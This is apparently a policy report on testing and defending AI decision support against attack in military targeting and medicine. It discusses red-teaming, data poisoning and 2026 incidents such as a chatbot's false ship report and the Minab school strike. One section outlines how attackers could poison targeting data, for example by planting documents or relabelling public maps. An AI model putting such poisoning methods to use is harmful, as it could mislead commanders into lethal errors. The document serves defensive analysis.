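Researchers can recruit 210 online workers in a day but may never be able to recruit 210 breast radiologists. Online workers are suitable for testing whether people see a warning or understand a display, but not for estimating how many professionals would accept a wrong diagnosis, because online workers lack the knowledge that might lead a professional to object. Even the West Point cadets, who were still students, followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. Researchers could reasonably use online workers to compare many safeguards, then test the best one on professionals.

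Researchers can make attacks realistically rare by giving each person a long run of sound advice followed by one attacked case. This preserves the trust a real user would have, but each person then supplies only one attacked decision, so a group needs about 290 people instead of 42.

Time pressure can also change the result. Fan and colleagues cite research in which people with more time to check an AI's suggestions accepted more of them and were more accurate. An attack that fails in an unhurried clinical review could therefore succeed in emergency triage. Experiments should include at least two time limits to detect such a difference.

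The effect of high stakes is less clear. Fan and colleagues cite some studies in which people used AI more readily when errors had serious consequences, and others in which they preferred their own judgment in extremely risky work such as surgery. Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the fear of missing a cancer, but researchers can at least make participants lose more pay for a miss than for a false alarm.

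The attack must also be strong enough to test the safeguard. An experimenter who tests their own safeguard against a fixed set of errors learns only how it handles those errors. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive search to defeat defences that fixed attacks had hardly affected, and the same could happen with people. A separate team with full knowledge of the safeguard should design the attack and have a chance to revise it after trying it on pilot participants.

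### What red teams and wargames add

A red team plays the attacker, looking for ways to make a system fail and using each result to decide what to try next. Ordinary testing isn't enough, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), because testers usually measure performance under selected conditions and assume that it changes smoothly in between. This works for most physical systems, but a machine-learning model that recognises a vehicle at 1,000 and 2,000 metres may fail at 1,400. The guidebook therefore recommends separate tests of average and worst-case performance, with red-teaming for the worst case.

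Automated red-teaming tools need to run many trials in a simulated environment, because people can't take part in thousands of trials and they learn from each one. A team could search for attacks against a statistical model of the user, as Li and Yin did with explanations, and then test the most promising ones on real analysts.

A successful red-team attack proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. Unsuccessful attacks are even harder to interpret, because 30 failed attempts rule out only a success rate above roughly 10%, and only for attacks like the ones the team tried.

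Wargames add an opponent who reacts and decisions that affect later ones. A commander who sees the targeting tool make an error in the morning may ignore it all afternoon, and the opponent can exploit this. An experiment with 20 unconnected cases would not detect this effect. But all the decisions in one game influence each other, so the whole game counts as roughly one observation, and few organisations have the resources to run dozens. Wargames are therefore better for discovering how an attack spreads through a headquarters than for estimating how much it reduces accuracy.

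The US Air Force's DASH 3 exercise (unrelated to the bait-task simulation of the same name) is an example of what existing exercises measure. Seven teams tested planning tools with American, Canadian and British operators. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the best machine-generated solutions were 97% viable, while the plans people made were 48% viable and took around 19 minutes. These figures compare the best machine results with typical human ones. They also don't show what operators would decide with a tool's help, or whether they would notice a corrupted plan. Organisers could test this by secretly altering some of the plans in half of the runs.

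Cohen regards the DASH exercises as a template for evaluating people and AI together. Because such tests are slow and costly, he proposes repeating them only when a model has improved enough to change how people use it to make decisions. This makes sense for measuring ordinary performance, but for security, the tests should also be repeated when a new attack appears, even if the model hasn't changed.

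### Test rules in defence

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) write in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that defence testers have concentrated on the technical product rather than on how it fits with its operators. Newer US rules cover both operators and attacks, but mostly in separate places.

The most detailed binding rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. Operational testers must evaluate how well people and the system work together, including whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Live-fire testers, who examine whether a system survives enemy action, must include data poisoning, evasion and other techniques against AI in their tests. Test plans must also account for conditions, such as malicious data poisoning, that could push the system outside its expected limits.

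A test team could meet all these requirements in one trial with real operators and a poisoned system. But the manual doesn't require the team to measure users' decisions during an attack, so it could apparently also comply by testing operators with a clean system and attacking the model separately. The manual excludes generative AI, so it doesn't apply to the language models that summarise reports for analysts.

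The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) comes closer to requiring a joint test. It requires cybersecurity tests during operational testing to include representative users in a realistic environment. But it covers cyber threats to any system, and it may no longer apply in this form because the 2024 manual relies on a later instruction.

The 2025 guidebook also calls for testing human-machine teaming and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. According to slides from the defence information centre CSIAC (2025), guidebooks explain how to do what instructions and manuals require of testers, so the guidebook is advice.

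In March 2026 the Pentagon and the US intelligence community asked companies for a common test system called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the system should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and run automated adversarial attacks. The announcement, quoted in Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), says that evaluation must show whether teams of people and AI do better than people or AI alone. If testers ran that comparison once with a clean system and once with an attacked one, they would have most of the five-group experiment. The published descriptions include both capabilities but no requirement to combine them, and the request to industry doesn't oblige anyone to run these tests.

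Other policies encourage faster deployment. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, reports that the January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and that a new board can waive testing rules not set by law. It adds that the office for operational testing lost about half its staff in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, the strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. Mission effects are closer to decision quality than model accuracy is, but 30 days is very little time to recruit and test 210 professionals.

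### Test guidance in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also separates user testing from security. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has one appendix on validating performance and another on evaluating usability. Henry and Forton (2026), who advise device makers, report that the draft makes detailed recommendations on the risks of misuse, interface design and validation testing. Separate FDA guidance on security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, covers the design, labelling and documentation of devices.

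Two other documents deal more specifically with AI. The FDA has recognised an industry report on security threats to machine-learning devices, according to the report's publisher, AAMI (2026). International regulators have drafted the *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (IMDRF, 2026), which has separate sections on human oversight, cybersecurity and clinical evaluation. These documents are recommendations, drafts or voluntary standards, so none obliges a manufacturer to test clinicians with an attacked system.

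The FDA has also narrowed what it reviews. Its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support helps determine which software counts as a medical device. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the new version drops the earlier discussion of automation bias and decisions under time pressure. More software that advises clinicians can therefore avoid classification as a device. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, so the change matters more for text-based tools such as language models.

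The FDA still asks whether the clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). The misleading passages in Chanda and colleagues' study suggest that this criterion offers weak protection under attack.

The rules for language models are not yet settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they are sold and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

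## What defence and national security cases show

No American defence rule clearly requires a test in which operators use a corrupted system, so real incidents are the best public evidence of how soldiers and intelligence analysts handle bad advice. Reporters have reconstructed two errors from 2026 in some detail. Both show what an attacker would have to get past, although neither appears to have involved an attack.

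### How Maven turns data into targets

The Maven Smart System is a targeting and intelligence platform that the data-analytics company Palantir built for the US military. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications in one display, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude, though by March 2026 the Pentagon was working to replace Claude after a dispute over limits on its use.

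*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration of Maven by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The software marks a possible target and moves it into a queue for military leaders to consider. People used to do this by hand across eight or nine systems. A commander still makes the final decision, so Maven is decision support, but it influences which targets the commander sees and how long anyone spends on each.

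Much of the data comes from outside the military. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, lists data brokers and social media among Maven's sources, alongside satellites and the military's own drones and sensors. The next table lists ways an opponent might affect each source, not reported attacks.

| Source | Who produces it | What an opponent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video and radar | The military | Put out decoys or transmit false signals |
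| Intercepted communications | The opponent | Send false messages where the military will hear them |
| Commercial satellite images | Private companies | Disguise the site, or alter images on the company's network |
| Data brokers' records | Companies that collect and resell personal data | Generate false location records with phones |
| Social media | Anyone | Post false reports and synthetic photographs |
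| Target database | Intelligence analysts | Mislead the analysts, or benefit from an entry that nobody has corrected |

An opponent can manipulate several of these sources without breaking into a secret network. That is true even of intercepted communications, because the opponent writes them.

Companies that supply language models to the military may not know how it uses them. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), an official at an AI company worries that the company had never validated its model for compiling target lists and couldn't see how the military was using it. A developer in that position also can't test the model against the attacks it is likely to face.

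### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article based on anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the regional special operations command answered CNN's questions.

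The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

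Officials discovered what the chatbot had done only shortly before the operation, when they examined the underlying intelligence. An analyst could have traced the sources of the twenty reports about the foreign brigade in the same way. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is not known which checks, if any, the report had passed before it reached the people planning the boarding.

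The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because a chatbot's answer presented as a standard report looks like the work of an intelligence service. Military officials trust such reports, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian account of CNN's story. The officials who read this one would have had no obvious reason to ask how the analyst had identified the cargo, even though most alarms about something this rare are likely to be false, as with the fake X-rays.

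Accounts differ on who combined the evidence. Most say that the chatbot joined public information with secret intercepts, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst combined them and gave them to the chatbot. If the chatbot found the public information by searching, anyone able to publish a web page might have been able to influence its answer, but if the analyst chose that information, an attacker would have had to deceive the analyst first.

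There is no public evidence that an adversary manipulated the chatbot or the information it used. One of CNN's sources treated the error as a hallucination, something the model made up, and said there had been others in the intelligence community. But outsiders can't test this explanation because the public doesn't know what the cargo was, which chatbot the analyst used or what public information the chatbot drew on.

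### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

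The first cause was old data. American records still listed the school building as military. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that by 2018 satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

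Old imagery can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, a year after the football pitch was visible. If both dates are right, anyone who checked the images for a school would probably have seen one.

The second cause was that the databases didn't share information. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it either. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and GAO had already criticised the programme in 2020.

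Several later checks might have caught the error. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's.

| Check | What reportedly happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's review in 2019 | The analyst saw the change, but the note never reached the target database | The Decoder |
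| Later reviews of the building | Nobody updated the database | The Decoder |
| Alerts to verify old intelligence again | Officials ignored them for "expediency" | The New Arab |
| Maven | Some staff expected it to find old or conflicting intelligence, but it didn't | Zee News |
| Civilian-harm team | No member reviewed the site, after staff cuts | Zee News |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | Unclear whether anyone did it | The Decoder |

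Six checks give less protection when they fail together than when they fail independently. If each caught 80% of wrong entries and they failed independently, fewer than one wrong entry in 15,000 would get past all six. But checks fail together when they rely on the same database, or when the people doing them are all short of time and skip them.

### What AI contributed at Minab

AI's role is harder to establish than the role of the old data. In earlier wars, staff could spend hours listing proposed targets and checking that each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources say some personnel at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on Maven to notice outdated intelligence.

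Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing indicates its software was at fault. Both sides may be right, because Maven could have worked as designed while its users wrongly believed that it checked for such flaws. They would then have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, much as an operator might trust Walter and colleagues' green box around a false contact.

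CNN's account fits poorly with this explanation. If the target-development platform issued repeated alerts about old intelligence, the software worked and officials overrode it. The platform may have been a different system from Maven, or different officials may have seen different things. The unpublished inquiry could settle this. Better software would fix missing alerts but not ignored ones, which call for more staff or a rule against overriding them.

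Reports also disagree about whether Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the claim that it did to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, describing Bloomberg's findings, says only that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* adds that no available reporting shows that an AI system decided on the strike by itself. The wrong entry predated Maven's role, and a purely human process could also have used it. AI probably contributed most by letting staff handle so many targets that nobody looked closely at this one.

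The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the government had neither accepted blame directly nor formally released its findings. In October The Straits Times reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Most of the detail therefore still comes from anonymous officials, who may want to shift blame towards or away from the software.

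No published account suggests that Iran or anyone else tampered with the data. The school operated openly, and the wrong entry was an American record that Americans had failed to correct.

### How an attacker could use the same paths

An attacker could cause another false report like the one about the ship just by planting a believable public document about a cargo. An analyst who sees that document next to classified intercepts may think the two confirm each other, even if the intercepts show only that the ship exists and where it is going. A third country that wanted the United States and China to fight would have an obvious motive to try this.

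The Minab case suggests an easier method, letting the opponent's records go out of date. If a headquarters moves out of a known building at night and leaves the lights on and a few vehicles outside, the opponent's target database becomes wrong without anyone breaking into it. An attacker with access to the analysts' network could also delete or hide a correction. At Minab, the correction failed to arrive even though no one interfered, and the gap went unnoticed until a strike, so a deliberate deletion might stay hidden as long.

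Some of the remedies create new ways to attack the system. Zee News reports that Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and that these tools have already found some anomalies. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag errors. Such a check would probably have helped at Minab, but people outside the military can propose changes to public maps. An opponent could try to have a barracks labelled as a school, so that the software removes it from the target list, or have a real school's label removed.

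A person should therefore review any target that conflicts with a public map, and the conflict should not settle the question automatically. The reviewer would need evidence that the map's editors don't control, such as a recent image. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that a targeter's work only starts with the first image and initial intelligence.

### When a crew believed itself over the system

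Greater distrust of decision-support systems does not always make decisions safer. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported a military code and said the aircraft was descending towards them, and the captain concluded that an Iranian fighter was attacking.

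The Navy's investigation found that the system's recordings contradicted the crew's account. It suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The cadets in the West Point experiment had a similar task, telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, but they were not under fire.

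The crew didn't consciously reject the system's advice. An operator had to compare successive altitude readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing, which is easy to get wrong in a hurry. Later researchers have also suggested that the crew may have asked about the wrong aircraft. The airliner's track number had changed, and its old number had gone to a distant American plane that was descending. If so, accurate information about that plane contributed to the decision to shoot down the airliner.

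Nobody manipulated Aegis, but an attacker who could swap two track numbers would produce the same confusion while every altitude on the display remained correct. An attacker who had made a crew distrust the system in the preceding weeks would make them readier to act on their fears. Training that teaches only scepticism carries the same risk. On the Vincennes, as at Minab, someone needed to recheck one particular fact, and a general attitude of trust or distrust would not have helped them identify it.

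### Data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that armed forces will attack the data behind AI decision support just as they attack bases and ships. Support systems work better with more data, so armed forces combine their own intelligence with commercial and public sources, but each added source also makes the system more exposed to attack. AI makes these attacks easier because it can produce false images, forged documents and disinformation in large quantities.

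Bresnick and Probasco's most original warning is that data poisoning can cause harm the attacker doesn't intend. A state may want only to fool a targeting system, but the result could be economic loss, civilian deaths or escalation. Ships' reported positions show how this could happen. They are used by navies, insurers, port authorities and merchant crews trying to avoid collisions, so false positions meant for a navy's software would reach all of them.

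Deception that succeeds can also harm civilians. If false data convinces an opponent that a warehouse is a command post, the opponent's missile hits the warehouse and the people working there. A country defending its own territory this way would be steering missiles towards its own citizens, so it has a reason to prefer deception that hides its forces or points to empty ground instead.

Escalation is a risk because the victim of a deception may not know it happened. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship by force, China would have seen an unprovoked attack, and blaming a chatbot's mistake might have sounded like an excuse. If a third country had planted the false cargo, both sides would have been acting on what they sincerely believed. This gives rivals a reason to have a way to tell each other quickly about AI errors.

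Bresnick and Probasco use the ship as an example of the danger of mixing sources. The case supports that point, but it was apparently an accident, so it isn't evidence that data attacks have begun. They predict such attacks based on incentives. The incentives look real, but an attacker often can't tell whether the poisoned data reached the system or changed a decision. A commander with a limited budget may prefer a missile, whose effects are easier to check.

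### What deception has been confirmed

There are well-documented cases of people being deceived through the sensors they rely on. In 2022 Ukrainian officials said that Russian drones had spotted wooden copies of American rocket launchers and that Russia had then fired cruise missiles at them. In June 2021 falsified position signals made the British destroyer HMS Defender appear in ship-tracking data to be sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed it in port in Odesa.

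Neither case is a confirmed deception of a military AI system. Russian operators may have chosen the wooden launchers by eye, and nobody has shown that the false track entered any navy's targeting software. But both cases show that the materials for such an attack are cheap and that states or their supporters will use them.

Some organisations now depend on the same kind of open data. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Chinese firm Jing'an claims to have tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft in the weeks before the Iran war by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications. If the firm relies mainly on signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, the United States could mislead it by broadcasting false ones, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

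Warnings about adversarial attacks are much more common than actual cases. Defense One (2024) reported on a study in which the AI Now Institute argued that opponents could easily game commercial models in military use. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes how poisoned terrain data could make a surveillance classifier misread a battlefield, and argues that the United States must prepare for the kinds of attack it might carry out itself. The RAND and TNO studies ran attacks, but against detectors that the researchers had trained or chosen.

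There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which an adversary corrupted a military AI system's advice and a commander acted on it. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because armed forces keep such failures secret, successful attackers have no reason to announce them, and a victim may record the event as an ordinary error. If someone had planted the false cargo in the Chinese ship case, the first public account might have looked much the same.

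### Speed against verification

The case for speed is that the side that decides first gains an advantage. Lyngaas traces this argument to the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The New Indian Express reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said AI helps his staff handle vast amounts of information quickly while people make the final decisions.

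Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't answer the objection. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a human is formally in control. As far as anyone knows, a person approved the strike at Minab, but nobody seems to have checked in time whether the building was still in military use.

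A simple comparison shows when a check is worth the delay. Let *q* be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the check catches, *H* the harm from striking a wrong target, and *D* the cost of delaying a strike. The check is worthwhile if

*qcH* > *D*.

If 1% of targets are wrong and the check catches 80% of them, the check is worthwhile whenever a wrong strike does more than 125 times as much harm as the delay. When the target is a mobile launcher about to fire, many people could die because of the delay, and a commander may reasonably skip the check. An hour's delay often does little harm when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, and staff can check the building before the war begins.

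The school was a fixed site, and its change of use had been visible for about eight years, so the need to act quickly on the day can't justify the failure to check it earlier. The Chinese ship was moving, but a cargo ship at 15 knots covers only 45 nautical miles in three hours, so aircraft could have watched it while someone reread the intelligence.

Forty-two people could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift if they spent 20 minutes on each, or about 333 hours in total. Finding 42 qualified people may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the AI programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely fill targeting jobs even in 2017. Cuts to the civilian-harm teams made the shortage worse. Armed forces could use some of the staff time that AI saves to check targets, but at Minab they seem to have used it to strike more of them.

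Blake argues in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority* that if armed forces can't be sure their data is free of tampering, decisions will slow to the pace that AI was supposed to replace. An attacker could cause this slowdown by proving that a few records are false, which would lead staff to check all of them by hand. Checking the important records in advance makes this delay less likely.

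Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Without figures, it will be hard to judge whether this works. According to the GAO report on the department, the January 2026 AI strategy calls for measuring AI's effect on missions. Two useful measures would be the share of proposed targets that a later check rejects and the number of known false entries, planted secretly in exercises, that reach the approved list. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians, and these two figures would make good answers.

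### What the law allows

Lyngaas reports that American law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI to make them. International law requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to confirm that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to do so. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The duty to check would still have applied if an opponent had poisoned the data, although a well-hidden deception might make the mistake more excusable.

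The law of armed conflict allows an army to deceive its enemy with ruses such as decoys, camouflage and false information. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, for example by pretending to be a medical unit. Giving the enemy false data about a tank's position is therefore usually lawful. Labelling a barracks as a school is much more doubtful, because an enemy that learns to ignore such labels may attack real schools.

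Outside armed conflict, a state that suffers an unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state stop, and they should be reversible as far as possible. These rules are hard to apply to data poisoning. The victim has to know who did it, which is difficult if the attack looks like an ordinary error, and states disagree about when corrupting data abroad is unlawful. Poisoning the other state's data in response is also hard to reverse, since analysts may already have copied the false claims into their own reports.
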